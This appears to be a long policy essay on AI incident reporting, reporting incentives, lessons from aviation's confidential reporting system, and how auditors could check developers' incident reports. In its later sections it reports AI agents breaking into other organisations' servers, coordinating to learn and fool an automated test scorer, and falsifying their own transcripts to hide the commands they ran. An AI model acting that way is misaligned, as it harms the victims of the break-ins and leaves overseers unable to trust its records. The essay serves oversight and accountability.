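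A fairer test uses only what forecasters could have known at the time. Governments revise their economic figures for months or years, so a model tested on the final figures has an unfair advantage. In *Early Warning Systems for Currency Crises with Real-Time Data*, Boonman, Jacobs and colleagues (2017) fitted their models to the years 1990 to 2009, then tested them on 2010 to 2014 using the indicator forecasts available at the time. Someone could test the eight AI criteria the same way by fixing their wording now, applying them to every incident and near miss reported over the next year, and using only the evidence officials had on each day.

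### Why officials hesitate to warn the public

The IMF and FSB keep the content of their exercise confidential. The IMF's *Forewarned is forearmed* (2010) gives two reasons: officials speak more openly in private, and the public might mistake an unlikely danger for the IMF's main forecast.

A public warning can also cause the crisis it predicts. If the IMF announced that a country's currency might collapse, investors could sell it immediately. Conversely, a warning looks like a false alarm if it leads a government to prevent the crisis. The journal version of *Early Warning Systems for Currency Crises with Real-Time Data* notes that the economist Matthieu Bussière calls this contradiction an "impossibility theorem".

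Acting on a warning is also politically difficult. In GlobalCapital's *Early warnings will focus politicians' minds, officials hope*, Jean-Pierre Landau, then deputy governor of the French central bank, stressed that governments face a "social choice", not a technical one, between acting too early, which may harm growth, and letting a bubble grow too large. Robinson adds that governments may be less willing to listen in quiet times, when weaknesses are also harder to see. Governments deciding whether to restrict a popular AI model face a similar choice, and they can't settle it with a threshold formula.

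AI warnings are less likely than financial warnings to cause the harm they predict, because most users can't make a model more dangerous by abandoning it. The main exception is a warning about an unfixed flaw, which should go first to those who can fix it. It is also easier to find out whether an AI warning worked, because economists can't observe a financial crisis that a government prevented. In the invented Lyon case, if Canadian hospitals closed the flaw and the agent then tried to enter, their logs would record the failed attempt.

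### Few serious cases, many ordinary ones

Economists could fit their thresholds to dozens of past currency crises, but AI has had few serious incidents with good records, so nobody can yet estimate how likely a set of criteria is to catch the next one. If a monitor caught all three serious incidents in a country, that would not show that it was reliable, because a monitor that catches only half of such incidents would do the same one time in eight.

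Meanwhile, the number of ordinary events is very large. Suppose developers run 100,000 agent tasks, and ten of them involve a serious break-in. An automatic monitor catches eight of the ten and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. Its noise-to-signal ratio is 0.0125, 20 times better than in the currency example. It still produces about 1,000 false alarms for eight correct ones, so fewer than 1 percent of its alarms are correct.

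A second check can remove most false alarms. If specialists examine every alarm, recognise 90 percent of the real break-ins and wrongly confirm 1 percent of the false alarms, about seven real cases and ten false ones remain. Roughly two alarms in five are then right, and other countries receive 17 messages instead of 1,000. However, the specialists miss one more break-in and need time for 1,000 checks. The calculation also assumes that they look at different evidence from the monitor. If they read only the monitor's summary, they will probably repeat its mistakes.

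A network should use sensitive monitoring inside companies and stricter criteria for alerts that cross borders. The events in question 3 are an exception, because waiting for a full second check could do more harm than a false alarm. For everything else, near misses, if somebody records them, are the best source of data until there are more serious incidents to learn from. If developers report only the cases they are sure about, the false-alarm rate will look low, and nobody will know how many real incidents they left out.

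## Why would developers and governments report against their own interest?

A developer or government that considers only its own interests will report an incident if it expects to be worse off staying silent. Laws can penalize failure to report, while confidentiality and limited immunity can reduce the risks of reporting. The American aviation system has collected more than 2.3 million voluntary safety reports by protecting the people who send them, but few companies joined a railway system modeled on it.

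### What a report costs

Suppose a developer tells a regulator how its agent got into a bank's servers. If the bank sues, its lawyers may obtain the report and use it as evidence. Customers may move to a competitor that looks safer only because it has disclosed less. Criminals could use the technical details to repeat the attack, and rivals could use them to learn how the agent works. The regulator may also open an investigation or restrict the product.

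A government that reports a break-in at its power grid reveals a weakness to states that might exploit it. If the AI agent responsible came from one of its own laboratories, the report also shows what that laboratory can do, and the country that receives the report may suspect a deliberate attack. Other countries may respond with restrictions, as they did with travel bans when South Africa reported the Omicron variant.

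### When silence pays

Let $c$ be the cost of reporting, $p$ the chance that others discover a hidden incident, and $F$ the penalty, meaning everything the party would then lose, including any fine. A party that cares only about cost reports when

$$p \times F > c$$

If reporting an incident costs 20 and the penalty for hiding it is 100, a party is better off reporting only when the chance of discovery exceeds 20 percent. Suppose that victims, journalists and employees would expose one hidden incident in ten. The expected penalty for hiding an incident is then 10, so the party says nothing. Audits would change its decision if they found more than one in nine of the incidents that everyone else misses.

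Audits matter more where penalties are low. If the penalty falls to 25, the chance of discovery must exceed 80 percent to deter concealment, and if it falls below 20, even certain discovery isn't enough. California's SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, which is little to a developer that could lose a $50 million contract by reporting, though the developer would still risk bad publicity if caught. Governments usually face no fine from other states, so they mainly risk losing their partners' trust and cooperation.

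Some companies report even when they could probably have stayed silent. Anthropic, for example, told two organisations about break-ins that neither had noticed. It may have acted on principle or expected the story to come out. The condition is still useful for designing rules, because a network has to work with its least willing members too.

If a duty to report begins when a company learns of an incident, the company can avoid the duty by not learning of incidents. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* notes that firms afraid of lawsuits may deliberately keep fewer records. Rules that penalize hiding incidents therefore also need to require companies to monitor their systems and keep logs.

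The table applies five remedies to the same invented case, with a 10 percent chance of discovery unless the remedy changes it.

| Remedy | What changes | Expected cost of silence | Cost of reporting | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 10 | 20 | The party stays silent |
| Mandatory duty | The penalty rises to 250 | 25 | 20 | Vague rules are easy to evade |
| Confidential voluntary channel | A report brings less publicity | 10 | 12 | Not enough here by itself |
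| Confidentiality with limited immunity | A report also brings less punishment | 10 | 6 | May shield negligence |
| Whistleblower protection | The chance of discovery rises to 25 percent | 25 | 20 | Employees may still be afraid |
| Reciprocity between states | A state caught hiding an incident also loses warnings worth 120 | 22 | 20 | Fails if nobody can detect silence |

### Nine industries and seven choices

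Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim, who wrote *Designing Incident Reporting Systems*, compared reporting in nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They describe each system by seven choices:

1. whether its goal is to learn from incidents or to hold someone accountable;
2. who sends and who receives reports;
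3. whether it covers safety, security or people's rights;
4. how far a danger must have developed, from a hazard to actual harm;
5. whether reporting is voluntary or mandatory;
6. whether the sender is named publicly, known only to the recipient, or anonymous;
7. what the recipient does with a report.

A reporting system's goal affects most of its other design choices. A regulator who wants to hold a company accountable needs names and penalties, but people who fear penalties are less willing to describe their mistakes, which makes it harder for others to learn from them. Wei and Heim found that systems rarely pursue both accountability and learning.

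Mandatory reporting can work. Wei and Heim cite a study of American laws that require companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general. Complaints of identity theft fell by 10.1 percent on average, possibly because companies became more careful. Some of these laws exempted encrypted data, and companies used the exemption even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1 percent. Carmakers also exploited unclear rules on reporting defects. One denied that a problem affected safety, then recalled its cars for it. An AI developer could likewise dispute whether an agent was really "out of control".

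Mandatory reporting usually covers only serious harm, so it misses most of the incidents engineers could learn from. In one hospital study, 82 percent of reported safety incidents harmed nobody, and fewer than 1 percent caused major harm. Reports of harmless mistakes depend largely on goodwill. In a survey of healthcare providers, 72 percent of physicians said they would be more likely to report if courts couldn't demand the reports as evidence, though survey answers don't always match behavior.

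### How aviation gets people to report their own mistakes

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia on its way to Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place six weeks before and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines. *Safety through confidentiality*, an article from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, adds that United Airlines had told the Federal Aviation Administration about the confusing language. The regulator replied that it didn't know what to do with the information.

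The FAA started its own reporting programme in 1975. Linda Connell, a former director of the system that replaced it, told AOPA that the programme received no reports in its first six months. The airline pilots' union objected to the FAA receiving the reports, because the FAA could also punish pilots. The FAA therefore agreed to pay for a new system run by NASA, which does not regulate airlines. The new system, the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), opened in April 1976.

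FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out the current procedure:

1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or anyone else sends NASA a report with a strip that identifies the sender.
2. NASA passes reports of crimes to the Justice Department and reports of accidents to accident investigators. The FAA receives both, with the names included.
3. For all other reports, NASA can contact the sender with questions. It then returns the strip as proof of filing, keeps no copy, and deletes any details that could identify the people involved.
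4. NASA sends urgent information to the FAA and others who can act on it, without names, and publishes what it learns from the rest.

The FAA can't use a report to punish anyone unless the report concerns a crime or an accident. It can still act if it learns of a violation from another source, but the sender avoids a fine or suspension if four conditions are met. The violation must have been inadvertent, and it must not have involved a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. The FAA must not have found the sender in violation of its rules in the previous five years. The sender must have filed the report within ten days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it. The words "should have known" make it harder to benefit from not looking for violations, and an AI reporting law could include the same words.

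In February 2026, ASRS received 8,846 reports and issued 36 alerts. NASA credits ASRS with contributing to several safety measures, including the rule against unnecessary cockpit conversation at critical moments, but acknowledges that nobody can count the accidents it has prevented. Connell said that about 42 percent of reports involve no violation, which means that many people report without needing immunity.

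A similar system for AI might have been useful before the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI staff saw early signs about six weeks before the break-in, roughly as long as the time between the near miss at Dulles and the crash. An engineer could have reported the signs to a neutral body, which could have told other developers without naming OpenAI. But those developers might not have understood the signs any better than OpenAI did.

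The railway version of ASRS, which NASA also runs, is a reason for caution. Only 23 of about 800 American railway companies joined, and some of them left because they thought it was ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that ASRS would transfer easily to AI, because developers compete fiercely and are reluctant to share technical details. The AI industry also has almost no unions, which help run reporting programmes for some airline staff.

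### Does immunity shield negligence?

In March 1979 the head of the FAA, Langhorne Bond, proposed ending immunity but keeping reports confidential. One report then protected everyone involved in an incident, even if a witness separately told the FAA about it. *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980) recounts the dispute that followed.

Bond said the FAA had completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, but that immunity had blocked another 116, about a quarter of the total. At least one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file whenever they might have come close to a violation. He also thought the FAA already knew most of the information it got from ASRS.

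Groups representing pilots, controllers and business aviation replied that immunity made people candid. About 70 percent of the reports contained information about human error, including mistakes that people wouldn't admit elsewhere. Only around 3 percent concerned possible violations. John Burton, who chaired the House subcommittee overseeing the FAA, found that about 28 percent of the blocked cases failed because the FAA didn't ask NASA about a report within the 45 days allowed. He blamed another 40 percent on faults in the FAA's equipment or procedures.

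Most of this evidence comes from people with a stake in the outcome. The strongest evidence for immunity comes from an earlier scheme for reporting near-collisions, which ran from 1968 to 1971. Reports fell sharply after the FAA withdrew immunity, and the scheme closed. But the FAA ran the scheme, so pilots' distrust of the agency may have contributed. Bond's 116 blocked cases are the strongest evidence against immunity, though the number doesn't show how dangerous the violations were. The waiver never covered accidents or crimes, and the FAA could still punish gross negligence if it had independent evidence, so immunity shielded ordinary carelessness more than the worst conduct.

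The two sides compromised later in 1979. Since then, only the person who files a report has had protection, and the FAA can finish its investigation and record a violation even when it imposes no penalty. ASRS received about 5,500 reports a year at the time of the dispute and 94,302 in 2017. More flights and online forms may explain much of the increase, so the narrower immunity could still have discouraged some people. But the system grew without blanket immunity. Nobody has tested whether it would have grown with confidentiality alone.

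Granting blanket immunity to AI companies would be riskier than granting it to pilots. A pilot has to write each report, whereas a developer could generate one automatically for every test and so shield itself from the consequences of careless testing. A safer rule would protect an employee who promptly reports an honest mistake or a near miss, but leave the company liable for any harm.

### Keeping learning and enforcement apart

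A network could have two reporting channels. Companies would have to report serious incidents to a regulator, which could punish them for failing to report. Employees and companies could report near misses in confidence to a body with no power to punish them. The Future Society recommends combining mandatory reports of severe incidents with voluntary channels for early warnings. AI security institutes could receive the voluntary reports, since they already rely on developers' cooperation and would probably lose some of it if they began punishing developers.

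Companies could also run confidential reporting channels for their own staff. NASA's *The Case for Confidential Incident Reporting Systems* describes airline programmes in which the FAA gives pilots limited immunity for reporting problems to their employer. Engineers at an AI developer would need similar protection from both the regulator and their managers.

The separation should protect the report but not the evidence of the incident. If a developer told the neutral body about a break-in, a regulator or auditor should still be able to find it in the company's logs and act on it. Otherwise a developer could shield any incident from the regulator by reporting it confidentially.

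### Whistleblowers

Sometimes a developer hides an incident and an employee objects. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which the state's governor requested, describes whistleblower protection as a key way to learn what developers don't disclose. California's SB 53 now includes such protections.

Protection can have a large effect because several people usually know about a serious incident. If ten employees know and each has a 1 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one reports it is about 10 percent. If protection raises each person's chance to 3 percent, the combined chance rises to about 26 percent, enough to change the company's decision in the example above. The real increase may be smaller, because employees who fear the same manager may all stay silent.

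Employees can also misunderstand an incident they only partly saw, or reveal a flaw that hasn't been fixed. Protecting employees who report to a designated authority, but not those who publish technical details, would reduce that danger. A company might respond to such protection by telling fewer employees about incidents, which would make the problems harder to fix. The Future Society also wants companies to offer a protected route outside the normal chain of management, so that employees can still raise a concern internally if their manager ignores it.

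An official who tells a foreign government about a hidden incident could face prosecution for revealing state secrets. Whistleblowers therefore have much weaker protection when they report to another state than when they report within their own.

### What states can offer each other

A government's main reward for reporting is that others will warn it in return. Suppose that reporting an incident would do it 20 units of harm, and that it would lose future warnings worth 60 units if its partners caught it hiding the incident. It should report if the chance of discovery is more than one in three. If the future warnings are worth only 15 units, the prospect of losing them isn't enough reason to report, even if discovery is certain.

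Uneven exchange is a problem for a worldwide network, because a country with many frontier developers may have to send far more warnings than it receives. The United States would carry much of the burden, while Australia would mostly benefit. The exchange would be more even between the United States and China, because both have leading developers and many potential victims.

Partners also have to determine whether a government hid an incident or didn't know about it. In the Hugging Face case, the US government would have had nothing to report until OpenAI recognised its own agents. If partners stopped sharing warnings whenever a notification came late, they would punish honest governments and lose useful information. Before withholding warnings, they would need evidence that the government knew, which an audit might provide.

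Governments could make reporting less risky by agreeing that a notification is not an admission of fault. Like the immunity in aviation, this would protect the notification itself while still letting victims seek compensation based on other evidence.

An early-warning network for AI could require every member to have something to contribute. The International Atomic Energy Agency generally requires countries to set up a national system before they join its incident reporting system, as Wei and Heim point out. An AI network with the same rule would have to decide whether state laws and voluntary federal practices are enough for the United States to qualify.

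## What would a compliance audit check, and how?

A compliance audit would check a developer's incident reports against its own records. The auditor would trace internal records to see whether they led to reports, search the logs separately, interview staff, and plant a test event to see whether anyone reports it. No law clearly requires this kind of audit yet. The closest real example, an outside investigation at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, covered one known incident but not what the company had reported.

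### Four claims to test

A developer that reports its incidents to an authority is in effect claiming four things:

1. it has reported every event that met the legal definition;
2. it sent each report before the deadline;
3. each report describes the event correctly;
4. each event is in the right severity class.

An auditor would need different records to check whether a report was on time and whether it was accurate. Suppose OpenAI had owed Australia a report on the Medicare break-in within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that it had happened. The auditor would look for OpenAI's first internal record of the access, because its email of 10 September can't show when the 72 hours began. That record existed by 12 August, so the report would have been due by 15 August at the latest. To check accuracy, the auditor would compare the email with the agent's activity record. If the email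 had mentioned only the files the agent read, it would have been incomplete, because the agent also wrote a test file to the server.

A wrong severity class can hide other failures. If an engineer marks a break-in as a minor bug, the developer sees no duty to report it, so it sets no deadline and writes no report for the auditor to check. The auditor therefore needs to see which events the developer decided not to report, and why.

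### From tickets to reports

Much of the work would start with tickets, the internal records that staff open when something goes wrong. To find missing reports, the auditor takes a sample of tickets and checks whether each one led to a report. The sample has to include tickets that staff closed as false alarms or ordinary software faults. The auditor also checks each report against the logs to find errors in the times, the systems affected and the extent of the damage.

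Tickets cover only what somebody noticed, and Anthropic didn't notice its earliest break-in of 2026 for about three months. The auditor must also search the logs without relying on the developer's alerts. One search might list every outside server that an agent contacted during a test that should have had no internet access. That search would probably have found all three of Anthropic's incidents, because they happened over a connection that people had left open.

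Interviews help where the records are ambiguous. Before the Hugging Face attack, for example, one team at OpenAI had seen an improvised message board, and other staff had dealt with a related outage. A ticket about the outage might mention only a failed server. An auditor who asked both groups whether they had seen anything odd could have connected the two events. Interviews work better before staff see the list of reported incidents, because the list may limit what they mention.

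Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) offer an interview protocol for outside reviews in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*. They also argue that few existing methods examine both the outcomes of an AI system and how a company builds and runs it. An audit of incident reporting has to examine both, since a developer with an excellent written procedure can still miss incidents.

A drill tests every step from detection to reporting. The auditor sets up a server that looks as if it belongs to another company, arranges for an agent to break into it during a test, and times how long the developer takes to notice, open a ticket, choose a severity class and send a report. One or two senior people at the developer have to know about the drill in advance so that they can stop it if it goes wrong. The authority that would receive the report also has to know, or it might mistake the drill for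 a real attack and warn other countries.

An audit needs several drills, because a developer that catches only half of the simulated incidents has a 50 percent chance of passing one drill but only about a 3 percent chance of passing five in a row. The drills also need to vary, because a developer could tune its monitors to recognise the previous one.

### Estimating what nobody reported

After the search, the auditor has two lists of incidents, those the developer reported and those the auditor found independently. The auditor can use the overlap between them to estimate how many incidents are on neither list. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next.

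Suppose the developer reported 40 incidents, the auditor found 30, and 12 are on both lists. The developer had therefore reported 12 of the auditor's 30, or 40 percent. If it reported the same share of all its incidents, the estimated total is

$$N = \frac{40 \times 30}{12} = 100$$

That means 60 incidents went unreported. The auditor found 18 of them, and nobody has found the other 42.

The 40 percent also helps to interpret a lack of reports, because it estimates how likely this developer is to report an incident. If the developer has a 20 percent chance of an incident in any quarter, a quarter without a report would still leave about a 13 percent chance that an incident had happened.

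With only 12 shared incidents, chance alone gives the estimate a margin of error of about 30 in either direction. The calculation also assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that the auditor is as likely to find an incident the developer reported as one it didn't. This is rarely true, because some incidents are easier for everyone to notice. The table describes a developer that really had 200 incidents, most of them subtle.

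| Type of incident | True number | Developer reported | Auditor found | On both lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conspicuous | 40 | 24 | 18 | 11 |
| Subtle | 160 | 16 | 12 | 1 |
| Total | 200 | 40 | 30 | 12 |

The totals are the same as before, so the auditor would again estimate 100 incidents, half the true number. Estimating each type separately would help. The estimate for conspicuous incidents would be about 39, close to the truth, but the estimate for subtle incidents would depend on a single shared case. A second shared case would halve it, and without any the auditor couldn't calculate it.

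The estimate can also be too high. The auditor will find fewer shared incidents if they search mainly where the developer doesn't monitor, or if they fail to recognise that a report and a log entry describe the same break-in. Finding six instead of 12 would double the estimate to 200.

Underestimates are probably more common, because an incident that left no trace in any log can't appear on the auditor's list. Building that list from the developer's own tickets makes the problem worse, because both lists then miss whatever the staff missed. It would be safer to treat the result as a rough minimum.

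### When a search finds nothing

An auditor might read a random sample of sessions, meaning single runs of a model, and find no incidents. This is weaker evidence than it seems. If $p$ is the share of all sessions that contain an incident, the chance that 3,000 random sessions contain none is $(1-p)^{3000}$. That chance falls to 5 percent when

$$(1-p)^{3000} = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p \approx \frac{3}{3000} = 0.1\%$$

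The auditor can therefore be 95 percent confident that no more than about 0.1 percent of sessions contain an incident. In a billion sessions, that could still mean up to about a million incidents. The true number may be zero, but the auditor can't establish that from this sample. To lower the limit to 1,000 incidents, the auditor would need three million sessions without an incident. Reading them at five minutes each would take one person about 125 working years.

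The limit also holds only if the reviewer recognises every incident in the sample. If the reviewer misses half of them, the effective sample is only 1,500 sessions, and the limit rises to two million incidents. The auditor can measure the miss rate by hiding known incidents in the sample and counting how many the reviewer catches.

If Anthropic's three incidents took up six of its 141,006 test runs, a random sample of 3,000 runs would have missed all six about 88 percent of the time. A targeted search, such as the one for outside servers, is much better at finding rare incidents, but it shows little about the sessions it didn't cover. An auditor would also need random samples to check for common problems that nobody thought to search for.

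### METR's six days at OpenAI

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the closest thing to such an audit so far. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI didn't pay METR, but it gave the team roughly $400,000 worth of free model use.

The team received more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' message board and about 1,300 transcripts of what individual agents did and thought, and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. It found that about 1,200 agents had used the board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from each other, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could fool it.

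METR needed three visits to get reasonably complete records. For the first two, it had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out the gaps, OpenAI used a simpler search for agents that had used the board and provided a larger, overlapping set of 1,196 transcripts.

METR checked this larger collection by taking 100 random messages and looking for the action that had produced each one. It concluded that agents in its transcripts accounted for well over 95 percent of the relevant activity on the board. If all 100 messages had matched, the calculation for empty samples would put the share at 97 percent or more. An auditor could trace tickets to reports in the same way.

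METR also found false records in at least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent. Agents had learned to make a transcript show one command while a different one ran. The fakes METR saw were small, obvious tests of the technique, but METR couldn't rule out subtler ones.

In this case the AI agents had altered the logs, so even an honest developer could unknowingly give an auditor false records. Comparing the logs with records that the agents couldn't access would reduce this risk. If the agents attacked another company, that company may have such records.

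METR had so much material that it had to leave most of the reading to AI. It used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models whose agents had taken part in the attack. One of the AI reviewers missed a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. METR noticed no deliberate deception but wasn't confident that it would have detected any. An audit of millions of sessions would also need AI reviewers, so hiding known incidents in the material would be even more important.

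The investigation didn't test OpenAI's incident reporting. OpenAI limited it to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and METR answered seven agreed questions, mostly about which models took part, what their instructions were, and what they did and why. None of the questions covered when OpenAI noticed the attack or whom it told. The agreed scope didn't include whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, which an auditor would need to know to judge whether the company had reported everything. METR also didn't see OpenAI's own report before publication and didn't check its claims.

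OpenAI could redact non-public information from METR's report. METR says that, except where noted, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. It also acknowledges that it knew a critical report might discourage other developers from inviting investigators, and that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions. METR stands by its conclusions, but an auditor that depends on developers' invitations has a reason to soften its criticism.

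METR thinks a thorough investigation would require much more access. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, investigators should be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. At OpenAI, METR couldn't run the main model or search the company's systems directly. Searching the training data would be the most useful addition for an audit of reporting, because it could find unreported incidents.

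### What an auditor takes on trust

METR had to rely partly on OpenAI's word that the transcripts were unredacted, though it saw no sign of redaction. Every auditor has to take some things on trust. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much an auditor has taken on trust. The last column of the table illustrates how this scale could apply to incident reports, which is not part of the paper's proposal.

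| Level | Use and feasibility | What the auditor takes on trust | For incident reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Best current practice; baseline for frontier AI | Much of the information the company provides, mainly about a particular system | The tickets and logs that the developer selects |
| AAL-2 | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers | Fewer of the company's statements, because the auditor sees more non-public information and looks at the whole company | That the logs the auditor searches are complete |
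| AAL-3 | Not yet feasible | Fewer assumptions than at AAL-2 | That no major system runs without logs |
| AAL-4 | Not yet feasible | No longer the company's honesty on important matters, because the auditor can rule out significant deception | Nothing that could hide an important incident |

Most of the procedure described above would fit AAL-2, because the auditor searches the logs independently but still has to trust that they are complete. An AAL-1 audit could check whether the reports match the tickets but would have trouble finding an incident the developer left out of both.

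Brundage and colleagues consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet technically or organisationally feasible. They call for research to make them practical and affordable, and for leading developers to try them out with auditors. The technical difficulty in auditing incident reports is showing that no incident was hidden. The auditor would need to know every computer on which the developer runs its models and be sure that the records on each one are accurate. The METR investigation shows how hard it is to be sure of the records, since the agents there had falsified some of their own.

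The organisational difficulty is easier to underestimate. A developer would have to give outside auditors a view of its internal systems, staff and decisions without exposing trade secrets or security flaws, and the auditors would need enough experts to use what they learned.

*Frontier AI Auditing* has several authors who work at organisations that assess AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have some interest in greater demand for audits. The scale is still useful because it stops a company from presenting a limited review as a full audit. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit can become misleading within days or weeks as systems change. They want findings to expire when the assumptions behind them no longer hold, and they want new reviews after serious incidents. A developer that passed an audit in March and replaced its monitoring software in April would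 need another check, at least of the new software.

### Standards for evaluators

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that test AI models, has a standard called AEF-1. It sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations, covering the evaluator's independence and access, and the transparency of the work. These conditions would help an auditor too, but they don't include a method for finding unreported incidents.

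Governments issued newer guidance in July 2026 through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) is for third-party evaluators, and AISI, the UK's AI security institute, describes it as the network's first best-practice guidance. Just Security's proposal would use this network, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, to host a rapid-response network. It has since refocused on the science of evaluating AI, so it might now be less suited to handling emergency warnings.

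Developers' own guidance, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), describes how outsiders can confirm a company's claims about its models' dangerous capabilities and the measures that limit them. The Forum's members use such assessments "where appropriate", which leaves the choice to each company. A developer could follow this guidance without anyone checking its incident reports.

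### Illinois's annual audits

In July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require independent audits of frontier developers. Its law, SB 315, requires them from 1 January 2028 for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) lists penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. They apply to developers that skip the audit and to those that fail to report a critical safety incident.

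It is unclear whether the audit has to cover incident reporting. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in a version from before the governor signed it, requires an audit of compliance with "this Section". That section covers the developer's safety framework, its published plan for managing catastrophic risks. The duty to report incidents is in another section, so on a literal reading the auditor could ignore it.

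Two other passages support a broader reading. The developer must describe in its framework how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, and it must follow that framework. An auditor would therefore have to examine how the developer handles incidents, even if not the reports themselves. The bill also lets federal rules substitute for the state's only if they require audits of incident reporting at least equivalent to those under the Act. That condition makes little sense unless the state's own audits cover incident reporting too.

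Law firms also describe the audit's scope differently. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) treats it as an audit of compliance with the whole Act, which would include the duty to report incidents within 72 hours. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes it as an examination of model risks and mitigations, which might exclude incident reporting. State officials could issue guidance to settle the scope before the first audits in 2028.

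Even the broad reading would leave out many of the 2026 incidents. The Illinois bill defines critical safety incidents in the same four ways as California's SB 53, and California officials judged the Hugging Face attack to be below their threshold. If Illinois officials agreed, an auditor could find the attack in OpenAI's logs and no report of it, and still have no violation to record.

The bill would give the auditor access to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, though the developer could restrict copying and note-taking. The auditor would only have to judge whether the developer has "substantially complied", so a developer that missed a few reports might still pass. The bill also requires audits to follow generally accepted standards, but AI incident reporting doesn't have an established one yet.

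Members of the public can also report critical safety incidents, so Illinois officials could make their own estimate of missing reports by comparing the public's reports with the developers'. The estimate would probably be too low, because the public and the developer are both more likely to notice conspicuous incidents.

Federal audits may also replace the Illinois ones. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that the state can accept compliance with equivalent or stricter federal requirements. The FRONTIER Act would override the state law altogether if Congress passed it.

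### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes as voluntary. It fits on one page, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Each company commits to four layers of control:

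1. internal controls that monitor its models and keep them from hacking other systems;
2. an internal team that makes sure the controls work;
3. an external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended;
4. an independent committee of the board that receives the auditor's findings and oversees repairs.

The accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or prescribe a testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. On 3 December the White House announced that the companies had agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

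OpenAI has signed agreements with four evaluators and connects this work to the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo Research will study whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. METR will assess alignment and monitoring during OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

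This work could show whether OpenAI would notice an incident, which matters because late detection caused most of the delay in several of the 2026 cases. None of the four assignments, as ITPro describes them, includes checking what OpenAI told authorities or victims. Shortly before OpenAI announced these agreements, California sued the company, and the state's attorney general alleges that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". Many of the alleged incidents may not have met any law's definition of an incident, but an auditor of reporting would still want the state's list to compare with OpenAI's own reports.

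The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes passages of the accord that commit companies to identify problems promptly and resolve them. The quoted passages do not require companies to tell a government, another company or the public about those problems. A developer whose agent broke into another company's server could therefore detect the break-in, repair the fault, inform its board and get a good report from its external auditor without ever telling the other company.

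## How could auditors and foreign inspectors get access?

Auditors can get access through a law or an agreement with the developer, while foreign inspectors also depend on the developer's home government. In 2026 most of the access that developers disclosed was voluntary. Since October, Anthropic has let six outside evaluators work in its offices on terms close to an employee's, and OpenAI announced narrower arrangements with four organisations in November. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) lost early access to some American models for a few weeks because the US government objected. These arrangements mainly concern how models behave, so they would have to change before anyone could use them to check incident reports.

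### What each kind of access can settle

Brundage and colleagues list more than 30 kinds of information that a developer could make available to an auditor. The table groups those most relevant to incident reports and shows which would help an auditor check that reports are complete, on time, accurate and in the right severity class.

| Access | What it can settle | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
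| Public interface, where anyone can query the model | Whether the model can do what a report describes | Whether the event happened |
| Model internals, such as the parameters | Whether the reported cause is plausible | Whether anyone reported the event |
| Activity logs and monitoring alerts | Whether reports are complete and accurate | Events that the logs missed |
| Computing records, which show what ran on which machines | Whether every system has logs | What happened in a particular session |
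| Governance records, such as tickets, emails and board minutes | Whether a report was on time, and who chose its severity class | Decisions that nobody wrote down |
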